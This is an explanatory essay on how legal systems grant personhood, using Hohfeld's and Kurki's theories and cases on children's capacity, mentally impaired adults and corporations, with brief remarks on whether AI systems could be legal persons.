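# How the law has granted personhood by function, from children and corporations to AI

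## What a legal person is

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as able to hold rights, bear duties or exercise legal powers in its own name. Lawyers call a human being in this role a natural person and any other legal person, such as a company, a university or a state, a juristic person. No obvious rule determines which entities qualify. A company can sue a customer who fails to pay, even though it has no body or feelings, while an elephant can suffer but cannot sue anyone. One explanation is that legal systems grant personhood by function and have rarely needed to ask about consciousness or feeling. Testing that explanation against real cases requires knowing what a grant of personhood contains and what "function" could mean.

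The term "legal person" has more than one meaning. In much legal writing it means only companies and similar entities, as Grear notes in *Law's Entities*, and COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, uses it that way in its glossary. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, uses it for both human beings and companies, so that a child and a corporation can be compared in the same terms. The word "person" comes from the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask, and some theorists want to return to that older sense. Gindis, in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, argues that a legal person is anything with the capacity to attract legal relations, and that the definition should not require humanity or rationality.

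### A bundle of separable parts

The standard analysis of legal relations comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers used the single word "right" for several different things, and sorted them into four pairs. Each pair describes one relation between two parties, seen from either end. (The loan and the garden below are Kurki's examples.)

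| One party has | The other has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a claim, or right in the strict sense | a duty | Ali has lent Maria money. Ali has a claim to repayment, and Maria has a duty to repay. |
| a privilege | no right | Jane may look into her neighbour's garden. The neighbour has no right that she look away, though he may build a fence. |
| a power | a liability | Ali can cancel the debt and so change Maria's legal position. |
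| an immunity | a disability | The neighbour cannot sell Jane's house, whatever he signs. |

Hohfeld also insisted on separating legal relations from the physical and mental facts that bring them about. He warned about the word "power", which ordinarily means the physical or mental capacity to do something. A legal power is the capacity to change legal relations, and someone can have either kind without the other. A fourteen-year-old may understand a lease and still be unable to sign a binding one. Legal rules determine which facts change a legal relation, and Hohfeld called these operative facts. For an ordinary contract he listed, among others, that each party is a human being, that each has lived a certain number of years, and that one made an offer which the other accepted. The list includes age but no test of understanding, though Hohfeld did not offer it as complete.

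A legislature can grant some of these relations of personhood without granting the rest. Most jurists have nonetheless defined the legal person by a single test. On what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, a legal person is whatever holds rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them. Requiring both rights *and* duties would exclude newborn babies, since nobody expects them to carry out obligations. But if either is enough, the definition becomes very broad. On one common theory, someone has a right whenever another's duty serves their interests, so animal welfare laws already give animals rights. Slaves in the American South also had rights, such as the right to appeal criminal convictions. The Orthodox View would therefore count both animals and these slaves as legal persons, although lawyers typically do not.

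Continental European lawyers prefer to describe legal personhood as a capacity for rights, a status that comes before any particular right. This works well for contracts and property but badly elsewhere. Kurki imagines a woman who can own a house and sign contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence, and it would be strange to call her a legal person.

Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats personhood as a cluster of "incidents", of which a legal person has many but need not have all. Passive personhood consists of the incidents that require no ability to act, including protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from ownership by others, and standing in court. If someone injures Mari, an infant in Kurki's example, a representative can sue in her name, and the compensation is hers. Active personhood consists of exercising legal powers oneself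 and answering for what one does. Solveig, an adult, signs her own contracts and can be prosecuted for her own crimes. Kurki admits that the theory's borders are fuzzy and that it gives no definite answer for some entities. This is tolerable for comparing cases, because the law often grants only some of the incidents.

"Legal capacity" broadly means the standing to hold rights and to use them with legal effect. Continental lawyers traditionally use the term only for holding rights, which even an infant can do, while writers on disability law often use it for exercising them. The ability to make decisions is separate from both. As Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* points out, it affects who can act for a person but not whether there is a legal person. Directors, for example, act for a company, and trustees act for a child.

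### Personhood as a policy choice

The American philosopher John Dewey gave the classic argument for treating personhood as a legal tool in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926). He held that in law "'person' signifies what law makes it signify", and that the word might mean only a unit that bears rights and duties. A company can be a person without sharing the properties of a human being, just as a wine can be dry without sharing those of dry solids. Dewey also pointed to the old common-law rule that an illegitimate son was *filius nullius*, nobody's son. A judge who applied the rule denied the boy the rights that went with birth in wedlock, without denying that he had a biological father.

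Dewey argued against the assumption that a thing must have some inner property, such as a will, before it can be a legal person. Ideas about that property had shifted for centuries with theology and politics, and people had used each of the rival theories of the corporation, as a fiction or as a real entity, to support opposite causes. Some ascribed real personality to groups to make them liable, as with trade unions, while others did so to shield groups from outside control. Courts decided cases without agreeing on any theory. Dewey therefore proposed to define the legal subject by its consequences. Rights and duties change how human beings and corporate bodies act, or what effects they have, but he thought molecules and trees would behave the same with or without them.

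Dewey's remark about trees is weaker than the rest. A tree that a guardian can defend in court may still be standing in fifty years, when an unprotected tree would not be. The guardian's power makes this difference only by changing what people do, but a charitable foundation also acts only through people, and Dewey did not object to foundations holding rights. His test therefore rules out fewer possible legal persons than he supposed.

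Forty-six years later, the New York Court of Appeals applied the same idea to foetuses in *Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corp* (1972). A court-appointed guardian represented foetuses of less than 24 weeks that public hospitals were due to abort. He asked the court to strike down the state's 1970 law liberalising abortion, arguing that the Constitution protects a foetus as a person. He lost by five votes to two. Judge Breitel, writing for the majority, accepted that a foetus was human and "unquestionably alive", that the unborn already had some interests in inheritance, and that a child born alive could recover damages for injuries in the womb. But he held that none of this settled the case, because it is "a policy determination whether legal personality should attach".

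Breitel left the choice to the legislature only "in most instances", and always subject to the Constitution, which in his reading neither gave the unborn legal personality nor required that they have it. He also granted that a legislature might choose unwisely or even unjustly. His ruling concerned who decides. Neither he nor Dewey said that legislators should decide by function, so their arguments allow a functional account without establishing one. Kurki notes that states have had much more freedom to settle the status of the foetus since the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, so American legislatures again face Breitel's question.

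Kurki does not accept that a legislature can make absolutely anything a legal person. It is hard to see what a statute would mean if it conferred personhood on, for example, a sip of coffee that someone took at 5.35 one afternoon. Kurki concludes that a legal person must at least be something for which things can go well or badly. In Kurki's view, the candidates are mainly sentient beings and organised groups, and possibly AI systems. On this account, inner experience matters at least for animals, since sentience is the obvious source of their interests.

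### Two meanings of "function"

Dewey and Breitel do not explain why legislators and judges grant personhood where they do. One answer is that they grant it by function, which can mean two things. They may grant it because of what the entity can do, such as understand a decision (a ground in ability), or because of what the status is for, such as holding an endowment after the donor has died (a ground in purpose).

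Ability and legal power do not imply each other. Dewey gave an example, though he was making a different point. Under the old common law, a married woman could not make contracts. If the law had let several married women form a corporation, the corporation could have made contracts, while its members still could not in their private affairs. The women's understanding, on which the corporation would have relied entirely, had not given them the power to contract. The corporation would have had that power because a trading body is of little use without it. Conversely, an infant who inherits a house cannot manage it, but her ownership still serves a purpose because it keeps the house for her until she can.

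The legal theorists Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, in a scheme that Kurki quotes, separate the conditions that trigger personhood, the legal consequences that follow, and the background reasons for linking the two. This separation helps to locate each ground. For a company, the trigger is typically registration, and the background reason is a purpose, such as encouraging investment. For an adult's power to contract, the trigger is a birthday, and the background reason is an ability that lawmakers presume people of that age to have. The reason cannot be read from the trigger alone, since neither registration nor a birthday is itself an ability.

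Kurki also distinguishes intrinsic reasons for granting legal personhood, which hold that an entity deserves it for its own sake, from instrumental reasons, which cover everything else. Ability can figure in both. One may think that adults who understand a choice are entitled to make it, or only that markets run better when such adults can make binding commitments. Not everyone accepts that ability is enough. In *People and Persons*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Wharton professor Eric Orts doubts that cognitive powers alone could justify legal personality for AI, even where they surpass human ones. He notes that companies at least consist partly of living people.

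### The view that dignity comes first

Many lawyers and philosophers reject this approach. They hold that human beings are persons before any legislator acts, and that a decent legal system recognises this. The best-known text expressing this view is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. Article 1 states that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights". Article 6 gives everyone the right to "recognition everywhere as a person before the law", and the word "recognition" implies that personhood already exists. Article 1 also describes human beings as endowed with reason and conscience, but neither article requires anyone to prove these abilities, so a newborn qualifies.

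Judge Burke, dissenting in *Byrn*, defended the strongest form of this view. He wrote that the right to life comes from a natural law that the American Declaration of Independence restated, so no legislature may sort living human beings into persons and nonpersons. He likened the majority's argument to one that Nazi lawyers had made at Nuremberg. John Finnis, a natural-law philosopher whom Kurki quotes at length, compares *Byrn* to *Dred Scott*, the US Supreme Court's ruling that black Americans could not be citizens. Finnis argues that in both cases judges let a theory of legal personality shut out arguments about injustice. He thinks they should have started from a true account of who persons are and read the law to fit it as far as possible.

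The objection has force, because if personhood is whatever lawmakers say it is, a statute that strips a people of it contains no legal mistake. A defender of Dewey can answer that a valid statute may still be unjust, and Breitel said nearly as much. Kurki adds that a constitution committed to justice and equality may give judges legal reasons to extend personhood, so that moral argument enters the law through the constitution's own text. But that protection lasts only as long as the constitution does.

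Companies are hard for the dignity view to explain, because hardly anyone thinks a holding company has dignity, yet it is a legal person. The sensible reply is that dignity entitles human beings to personhood without limiting what else legislators may make a legal person. This version of the view is compatible with much of Dewey's account. On this view, function still cannot fully explain personhood, because human beings now have passive personhood from birth, with no test of ability or usefulness.

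### Placing the sides

The Australian legal scholar Ngaire Naffine mapped this dispute. Naffine (2003), in *Who are Law's Persons*, separated jurists who think that law's person should match a metaphysical person, with a soul or the power of reason, from jurists who regard it as a convenient abstraction. Grear sets out the three conceptions that Naffine found in case law and theory:

- **The bare legal unit** is a formal capacity to bear rights, and it need not belong to a human being. Dewey and the *Byrn* majority argued in these terms.
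- **The human being** is a person from birth to death, as the law defines birth and death. The Universal Declaration is the model, and Burke wanted to start the clock at conception.
- **The responsible subject** is the rational adult who makes contracts and answers for crimes. Solveig qualifies, and Mari does not yet.

Naffine and Grear both doubt that the bare unit stays bare in practice. Naffine complains that its defenders stop theorising just as the topic gets interesting, when a legal system has to fill the empty form. Grear argues that legal systems have usually filled it with the responsible subject, whom lawyers pictured as a self-reliant man of property, to the disadvantage of everyone who resembled him less. If that is right, the claim that anything can be a legal person may be true but explain very little about whom lawmakers have chosen.

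Only particular cases can show how legal systems have decided on personhood, and the same questions apply to each. Did the legal system grant only protection and property, or also powers to act? Did it base the grant on an ability, a purpose or something else? Who was meant to benefit? The holder of a right and its beneficiary can differ. Dewey noted that the people whom a charitable foundation helps have no rights in the matter. Who acts for the entity? And did anyone ask about inner experience before granting or refusing the status? The lack of any mention of feeling in a statute is weak evidence by itself, because legislators may have thought feeling irrelevant or, with a human child in view, never doubted it.

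## How children gain legal powers

In ancient Rome, a child whose father had died might inherit land and slaves at the age of two. Someone had to act for her, and the jurists had to decide when that help would end. *Infans, Infantia*, an entry in Smith's dictionary of classical antiquities, sets out the ages. Until the end of the seventh year, a child was an *infans*. The word literally means someone who cannot speak, but the jurists used it for someone without the understanding that legal speech requires. From then until puberty, at 12 for girls and 14 for boys, the child could do legal business with the authority of a guardian, called a tutor. After puberty, young people could act alone, but until 25 they could have a curator to help manage their property.

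A ward past infancy could improve her legal position without her tutor's agreement, but could not worsen it. Romans made many contracts by question and answer. If a neighbour promised the ward ten coins in this way, he owed her the money, but if she promised him ten coins, she owed him nothing unless her tutor had agreed. If she sold something without her tutor's agreement, she could hold the buyer to the bargain, but he could not hold her to it.

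A child's ability to judge explains only part of this rule. In *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, the jurist Gaius likened infants and children barely past infancy to the insane, because none of them could judge for themselves. He added that lawyers interpreted the rules more generously when the child stood to gain. An eight-year-old girl understands a good bargain no better than a bad one, but the rule treated the two differently because its purpose was to keep her property intact until she could look after it.

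The jurists also disagreed about how to tell when a boy had reached puberty. The school that followed Sabinus and Cassius looked at his physical development, while the other set the age at fourteen. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian chose fourteen because he considered it indecent to inspect boys' bodies, as earlier Romans had thought it indecent to inspect girls. He did not argue that age was a more accurate measure. Physical puberty was a poor guide to whether a boy understood a loan anyway. *Infans, Infantia* gives a more practical reason for the fixed ages, which is that lawyers needed one limit for every case, even though many children close to puberty understood a good deal.

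All this applied only to children free of a father's power. A Roman whose father was alive normally stayed in that power at any age, even if he became a consul or commanded an army. Most of what he acquired belonged to his father, so he could own less in his own name than a two-year-old orphan.

### Crime and the age of majority

English judges held that a child under seven could not commit a crime, whatever the evidence. They presumed that a child between seven and fourteen was *doli incapax*, incapable of wrongdoing, but a prosecutor could rebut this by proving that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not just naughty. Parliament later raised the lower limit to eight, and in 1963 to ten.

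In the 1990s, High Court judges declared the presumption obsolete in the case of a twelve-year-old whom police had caught tampering with a motorcycle in Liverpool. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored it in *C v DPP* (1995) and left its future to Parliament. The government's 1997 white paper *No More Excuses* argued that it defied common sense to presume that children of ten and over did not know when an act was seriously wrong. Section 34 of the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 abolished the presumption, and in *R v JTB* (2009) the House of Lords confirmed that the Act had also abolished the defence. Parliament had replaced an individual test of ability with a fixed age, so a ten-year-old in England can no longer escape conviction by showing that he did not know his act was seriously wrong.

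The age of majority, at which a child gains an adult's general powers, was 21 for centuries. The legal historian T. E. James, in *The Age of Majority* (1960), traced that figure to medieval knights, who needed to be strong enough to fight in heavy armour. It remained 21 for several hundred years after such armour fell out of use. In 1967 a committee under Mr Justice Latey recommended 18, arguing that most people of that age were ready for adult responsibilities and that the change would also benefit business and the courts. Parliament adopted the change in the Family Law Reform Act 1969.

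### Gillick and the test of understanding

The same Act let people of sixteen and seventeen consent to medical treatment, but did not settle whether younger children could. The House of Lords addressed that question in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). In December 1980 the health department had told doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under sixteen without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had four daughters under sixteen, wrote to her local health authority forbidding its staff to do so. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor's judgment, and she sued. She lost at trial, won in the Court of Appeal and lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two, although five of the nine judges across the three courts sided with her.

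Her lawyers argued that a statute giving sixteen-year-olds the power to consent implied that nobody younger had it. Lord Fraser and Lord Scarman replied that the same section expressly preserved any consent that would have been valid before the Act. Fraser thought it close to absurd that a fifteen-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. Children under sixteen could already make some contracts, sue, and give evidence on oath.

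The judges then had to decide whether a mother's rights blocked the child's consent. Fraser and Scarman held that parents have authority over children for the children's benefit, so that the parents can carry out their duties. Scarman relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, who had derived parental power from parental duty. Blackstone had also written that a boy could swear allegiance at twelve, consent to marriage at fourteen and act as an executor at eighteen, all before majority at 21. Scarman concluded that a parent's right to decide on treatment ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to grasp fully what the treatment involves. A judge or jury must decide in each case whether the child has reached that point.

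Scarman set a high standard for contraception. A girl had to understand the doctor's advice and be mature enough to weigh her relationship with her parents, the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion, and the health risks of sex at her age. Fraser gave doctors five conditions. The girl must understand the advice, and the doctor must have failed to persuade her to involve her parents. She must be very likely to have sex with or without contraception, her health must be likely to suffer without it, and her best interests must require it. Only the first condition concerns her understanding. Lord Bridge agreed with both speeches, so the majority never had to choose between Scarman's emphasis on ability and Fraser's mixture of ability and welfare.

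The two dissenters also disagreed with each other. Lord Brandon held that contraception for a girl under sixteen was unlawful even if her parents approved, because it encouraged an act that Parliament had made criminal for the man. He also feared that a girl could get it by threatening to have sex anyway. Lord Templeman accepted that an intelligent fifteen-year-old could consent to having her tonsils removed, but doubted that anyone under sixteen was mature enough to decide about sex. He also pointed out that a doctor in a clinic knows only what the girl tells him. Templeman did not deny that understanding matters, so his disagreement with the majority was largely about how much understanding the decision requires.

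A stronger practical objection came from Lord Justice Parker in the Court of Appeal, who thought it unworkable to assess each child for each decision. Victorian judges had gone further. In *R v Howes* (1860), Chief Justice Cockburn refused to let a girl's "intellectual precocity" bring forward the age at which she could choose to leave her father, since a precocious girl might be in more danger. He took the age of sixteen from statutes against abducting girls. The first dated from 1557 and, in Fraser's view, existed to protect heiresses' property. Scarman conceded that an individual test is less certain than an age limit, but he accepted this uncertainty because growing up is continuous and because he trusted doctors, whose profession could punish abuse.

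Doctors and officials have since applied the test well beyond contraception. The minister Lord Hunt told Parliament that the government regarded it as a general principle, though only the courts could fix its exact scope (Hansard, 2002). ABDO's *Gillick Competence*, a guide for opticians, tells practitioners to presume capacity from sixteen but not below, and to require more understanding for more serious decisions. A child may therefore be competent to agree to an eye test but not to surgery.

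### Consent without a right to refuse

The Court of Appeal has twice held that a child who understands enough to consent to treatment does not necessarily have the power to refuse it. *Re R* (1991) concerned a fifteen-year-old with a fluctuating psychotic illness who refused antipsychotic drugs when she was lucid. The judges held that she was not competent, because her understanding came and went, and that a court could in any case overrule a competent child. Lord Donaldson compared consent to a key that unlocks treatment. The child and the parent each held a key, so either could authorise treatment.

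In *Re W* (1992), a sixteen-year-old with anorexia refused to move to a specialist unit. The 1969 Act gave her the power to consent to treatment, but the judges held that it gave her no veto, and they authorised the move. Donaldson regretted having compared consent to a key, since keys can also lock doors. He preferred to compare it to a flak jacket, because it protects the doctor from legal action. The doctor needs consent from only one person, either the patient or someone with parental responsibility.

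*Re E* (1990) shows the effect of the age line clearly. A fifteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia refused blood transfusions. The judge found him intelligent but thought he did not grasp what dying without them would be like, and authorised the transfusions. After turning eighteen, he refused further transfusions and died. In 2021, in two more transfusion cases, the Court of Appeal confirmed that courts can still override refusals by sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds.

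These rulings can be defended on the ground that refusing life-saving treatment may take more understanding than accepting it. That justifies *Re E*, but not the statement in both Court of Appeal cases that judges may overrule a child who does understand. The judges' reason for that was to keep children alive until adulthood. An English teenager is therefore somewhat like a Roman ward, because she can accept a benefit alone but cannot turn down what others think she needs.

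In *Bell v Tavistock*, the courts considered whether judges could replace the *Gillick* test with an age limit. Keira Bell began taking puberty blockers at sixteen as a patient of a gender identity clinic, and later regretted it. In 2020 the High Court listed what a child would have to understand before consenting to the drugs, including possible effects on fertility and later sexual relationships. It said that a child of thirteen or under was highly unlikely to be competent, and doubted that those of fourteen or fifteen would be. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in 2021, holding that doctors must assess each patient and that judges should not generalise by age. In December 2024 ministers banned new private prescriptions of the drugs to under-18s for gender identity treatment, citing safety. Even a competent child can consent only to treatment that a doctor may lawfully offer.

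### American courts and the Convention

The US Supreme Court recognized some of children's legal powers as constitutional rights. *In re Gault* (1967) concerned Gerald Gault, a fifteen-year-old whom an Arizona judge had sent to a state institution for up to six years over an obscene phone call. An adult would have faced at most a fifty-dollar fine or two months in jail. The Court held that a child facing confinement has the right to be notified of the charges, have a lawyer, question witnesses and stay silent. Gault did not have to prove that he was mature to have these rights, and a child's limited understanding, if anything, increases the need for a lawyer.

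*Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969) upheld pupils' right to wear black armbands at school to protest against the Vietnam War, and called students "persons" under the Constitution both in school and outside it. *Planned Parenthood v. Danforth* (1976) struck down a Missouri law that gave parents an absolute veto over an unmarried minor's abortion. In *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979), the leading opinion allowed a state to require parental consent if the girl could instead go to a judge and show either that she was mature enough to decide or that an abortion was in her best interests. Both abortion decisions depended on a constitutional right that the US Supreme Court withdrew in 2022, but they remain similar to *Gillick* as examples of how judges have used maturity.

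In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Court used maturity to limit punishment, ruling five to four that no one could be executed for a crime committed before eighteen. Christopher Simmons had planned and committed a murder at seventeen, and Missouri had sentenced him to death. Justice Kennedy wrote that adolescents are more impulsive than adults, more open to pressure and less settled in character. He admitted that these qualities do not disappear at eighteen and that some seventeen-year-olds are more mature than some adults. He still chose a fixed age over the individual assessment that Scarman had entrusted to doctors, because a jury confronted with a brutal killing might give the defendant's youth too little weight.

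Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which the United States has not ratified, governments should recognise that the transition to adulthood is gradual. Article 5 protects the role of parents in guiding a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Article 12 gives every child who can form views the right to express them in matters affecting the child. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but may still decide against them.

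Kurki uses a Finnish law on religious membership to distinguish several steps between a child being heard and deciding alone. Custodians decide for a child under twelve. From twelve, nobody can change the child's religious affiliation without the child's written consent, so the child can block a change but not start one. From fifteen, the child can join or leave a religious community with the custodians' written consent, and from eighteen that consent is no longer needed. The law grants each power at a fixed age, but the sequence roughly follows the growth of children's understanding.

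### When reasoning and self-restraint mature

Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Roper*, accused the American Psychological Association of inconsistency. It had told the Court in an earlier abortion case that adolescents could decide as well as adults, and now it described them as too immature for full blame. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and colleagues answered the charge in *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?* (2009), using tests of 935 Americans aged 10 to 30. They measured reasoning with tasks such as remembering strings of digits and producing words quickly. They assessed what they called psychosocial maturity by measuring impulsiveness, thrill-seeking, resistance to peer influence, attention to risk and thought for the future.

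Scores on the reasoning tasks improved until about sixteen and then levelled off. Psychosocial maturity did not differ significantly among the age groups from ten to seventeen, but it was higher in people of 22 and over than in those of sixteen and seventeen. Steinberg's team concluded that both of the Association's claims could be true. A girl who consults a doctor and takes several days to decide can use her reasoning, while a boy in the middle of a robbery with friends needs self-restraint.

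Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, checked whether this pattern was only American. They tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries, including China, Colombia, Jordan, Kenya and Sweden. Cognitive capacity again reached adult levels at around sixteen, while psychosocial maturity did so only after eighteen. They recommended separate legal ages for calm decisions and for conduct under pressure or excitement.

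The findings support having more than one legal age, but they do not show exactly what those ages should be. Both teams compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. Their curves show averages, and many fifteen-year-olds outscore many adults. In a 2009 reply to Steinberg, the psychologist Kurt Fischer and colleagues objected that short laboratory tasks miss complex kinds of reasoning that keep developing into the twenties. A digit-span test, for example, shows little about whether someone can weigh a treatment that may leave them infertile.

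### Voting at sixteen

Voting seems to be a decision people make calmly, so this research gives some support to a voting age of sixteen. The British government is trying to adopt that age for all UK elections. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds in Scotland and Wales can already vote in devolved elections, but the voting age for the House of Commons is still eighteen. Stephen Morgan MP's *Portsmouth’s 16- & 17-year-olds a step closer to voting* (2026) records the Commons' third-reading vote on the Representation of the People Bill, which went to the House of Lords in September. According to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill*, it was in committee there on 1 December 2026 and had not yet become law.

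The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government argues in *Votes at 16* (2026) that today's decisions will affect young people for the rest of their lives, and that voting early will build a lasting habit. Ministers have not based their case on tests of understanding. Young people could register from fourteen, so that they are ready for an election on or soon after their sixteenth birthday. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for the change, supports the argument about habit in its *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) with evidence from Austria, Germany and Scotland. People there who gained the vote at sixteen or seventeen were more likely to keep voting into their twenties than those who first voted at eighteen. The group suggests that this is because most sixteen-year-olds still live at home and attend school, whereas many eighteen-year-olds have just moved.

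UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox to change the new voting age from 16 to 17, which they put forward to find out why the government chose 16. Lord Udny-Lister would keep the voting age at 18 to match the minimum age for standing for the Commons, a reason that doesn't depend on what younger people can understand.

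### A fifteen-year-old in England

If a fifteen-year-old in England buys a winter coat that she needs, she must pay a reasonable price for it. If she signs up for something that is not a necessity, the seller usually cannot enforce the contract against her, though she can enforce it against the seller. English judges make exceptions for necessities and for beneficial contracts of work or training, because otherwise few people would supply or employ her. The exceptions can be narrow. The footballer Wayne Rooney signed with an agent at fifteen, and in 2006 the High Court held that the contract did not bind him, because he already had a place at a football club and did not need the agent to earn his living.

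Leah can agree to have a broken arm set if she understands what the doctor proposes. If she refuses an operation that would save her life, a court can authorise it anyway. Next year the law will presume that she can consent, so the doctor will no longer have to establish that she understands.

If she steals a phone, she can be prosecuted, as she could have been since she turned ten. She would probably appear in a youth court and face a lighter sentence than an adult would, but her lawyer could not argue that she was too young to know that stealing was seriously wrong.

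Leah cannot make a valid will until she is eighteen. If she died tomorrow, her savings would normally go to her parents. Before the Wills Act 1837, boys could leave their personal property by will at fourteen and girls at twelve, so a girl of Leah's age could have made one. She also cannot vote, and will have to wait until she is sixteen even if the bill passes.

These ages make more sense as responses to different worries than as measures of ability. Criminal responsibility has the lowest age, even though self-restraint matters most there and the research finds that it matures late. Making a will has one of the highest, even though Leah could write one alone over several weeks. The limit on contracts protects her from traders, and the low age for crime lets courts intervene early to protect other people. Doctors can treat a girl who will not talk to her parents because the alternative may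 be no treatment at all. Lawmakers considered beliefs about what children understand in every case, but those beliefs did not determine the ages.

### Rights before any ability

Under English law, Leah became a legal person when she was born alive, fifteen years before any of these questions came up. A judge in *Paton v British Pregnancy Advisory Service* (1978) held that a foetus can have no right of its own until it is born and has an existence separate from its mother. At birth, a child can also gain rights based on earlier events. Kurki explains that in Western legal systems, a child whose father dies during the pregnancy can inherit from him if the child is later born alive. An English statute of 1976 also gives a child born disabled a claim for some injuries in the womb, like the one Breitel mentioned in *Byrn*.

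A newborn has none of the abilities that contract and criminal law require. Kurki imagines an infant, Lauri, whose guardian Maria looks after his rights and duties. Lauri's property is held for his benefit, but Maria must pay any tax on it, and that task would pass to any guardian who replaced her. Kurki therefore thinks it misleading to say that the baby himself has duties. In England, trustees would hold legal title to any land for his benefit. These arrangements give Lauri passive personhood from his first day, while active personhood comes later, piece by piece. Scarman likewise said in *Gillick* that English law had always treated children as persons with rights. His test of understanding determined which children could consent to treatment, and a girl who failed it kept all her legal protection.

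A newborn may count as a legal person because it is expected to become an adult. Unlike a chair, a newborn will probably be able to sign a lease in twenty years. This expectation explains much about guardianship. Trustees preserve a child's property because they expect the child to take it over, and English parents lose authority as their children grow. Without that expectation, a legal system would have little reason to set ages at which children gain legal powers.

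The reply explains personhood itself less well. A healthy foetus in the last week of pregnancy has almost the same future as a newborn, but becomes a legal person only at birth. The reply has even more trouble with newborns who lack that future. In 1992 Theresa Pearson was born in Florida with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain is missing. Doctors expected her to die within days and never to be conscious. Her parents asked the courts to declare her dead so that surgeons could give her organs to other babies. The Florida Supreme Court refused because her heart was beating and she was breathing, which meant she was alive under Florida law.

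A defender of expected development can argue that human beings normally acquire these abilities, even if Theresa never would. That may be a good moral reason to protect her, but it isn't based on any ability she had or would develop. It is close to the dignity view, which holds that being human is enough. It also gives inner experience no role in her case. The judges knew that she would never be conscious and still gave her the protection of a living child.

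## Adults whose ability to decide is in doubt

In England, anyone who doubts that an adult patient understands a treatment must show that the patient does not. A fifteen-year-old, by contrast, must satisfy a doctor that she understands the treatment before she can consent to it alone.

Legal systems have judged an adult's capacity in three ways. Under a status test, a diagnosis or disability determines whether the person has capacity. According to a UN review quoted by the International Disability Alliance (2025), North Korea's civil law makes people with certain physical disabilities act through parents or guardians, however well they can think. Under an outcome test, an unwise choice counts as proof that the person lacked capacity. Under an ability test, which lawyers call "functional", what matters is whether this person can make this decision now. A woman with dementia may be unable to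 weigh up the sale of her house and still be able to decide where to spend Christmas. A status test would take both decisions from her, and an outcome test would leave her only those that other people found sensible.

### The Mental Capacity Act

Parliament adopted a test of a person's ability to decide for England and Wales in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Everyone is presumed to have capacity, and whoever disputes this must prove that the person lacks it. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so, and they may not infer inability merely from an unwise choice.

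Under section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act, a person cannot make a decision if she lacks any one of four abilities:

- **Understanding** the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing. She passes if she can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures.
- **Retaining** the information, if only for a short time.
- **Using or weighing** it in reaching the decision.
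- **Communicating** the decision by any means. A paralysed patient who can blink for yes or no can do this.

The ability to weigh information is the hardest part of mental capacity to assess. A patient with anorexia may describe the risks of starvation accurately but be unable to give them any weight when she decides whether to eat.

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary. If two men refuse an operation and neither can take its risks into account, one because of brain damage and the other because he is stubborn, only the man with brain damage can lose the right to decide under the Act. This requirement protects eccentric people from interfering doctors, but it also means that only people with an impairment can fail the test.

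A nurse or carer usually assesses the person's capacity, and few cases reach a judge. The Act protects her from liability if she takes reasonable steps to check capacity, reasonably believes that the person lacks it and acts in the person's best interests. She must consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values. Someone who lacks the capacity to buy necessary goods must still pay a reasonable price for them, just as a child must. Nobody can consent to marriage or vote on the person's behalf.

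### The man who refused an amputation

English judges tested whether people were able to decide for themselves before Parliament put such a test into law. *Re C*, which Mr Justice Thorpe decided in October 1993, concerned C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia. He had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, after stabbing a former partner. That September, doctors found gangrene in his foot. A surgeon expected him to die soon without an amputation below the knee, and put his chance of surviving with milder treatment at 15 per cent at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital would not rule out amputating later, so he asked the High Court to forbid it.

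*The Right to Choose* (1994), a comment in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, sets out the evidence on C's capacity to decide. C had delusions of persecution, but nothing suggested that he blamed his doctors for the gangrene. An outside psychiatrist thought his illness had reduced his capacity without destroying it. The surgeon had met many patients who refused to lose a limb, and pointed out that the amputation carried a 15 per cent risk of death. C's own psychiatrist considered him incapable of deciding, but nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. Thorpe thought her belief that C was about to die had affected her judgment of his capacity.

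Thorpe found that C had understood and retained the information, believed it "in his own way" and reached a clear choice. He therefore granted an injunction. According to The Independent's *Law Report*, it barred the hospital from amputating now or in the future without C's written consent. The later Act does not separately require belief, though a patient who flatly disbelieves his doctors may be found unable to understand or weigh the information.

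Thorpe took his principles from *Re T* (1992), in which a woman had refused a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that her refusal did not bind the doctors. Lord Donaldson said that an adult may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for none, but that refusing requires more capacity when the consequences are graver. The result of an ability test therefore still depends partly on how dangerous the choice is. Age matters too, since C kept a right to refuse that the sixteen-year-old in *Re W* did not have.

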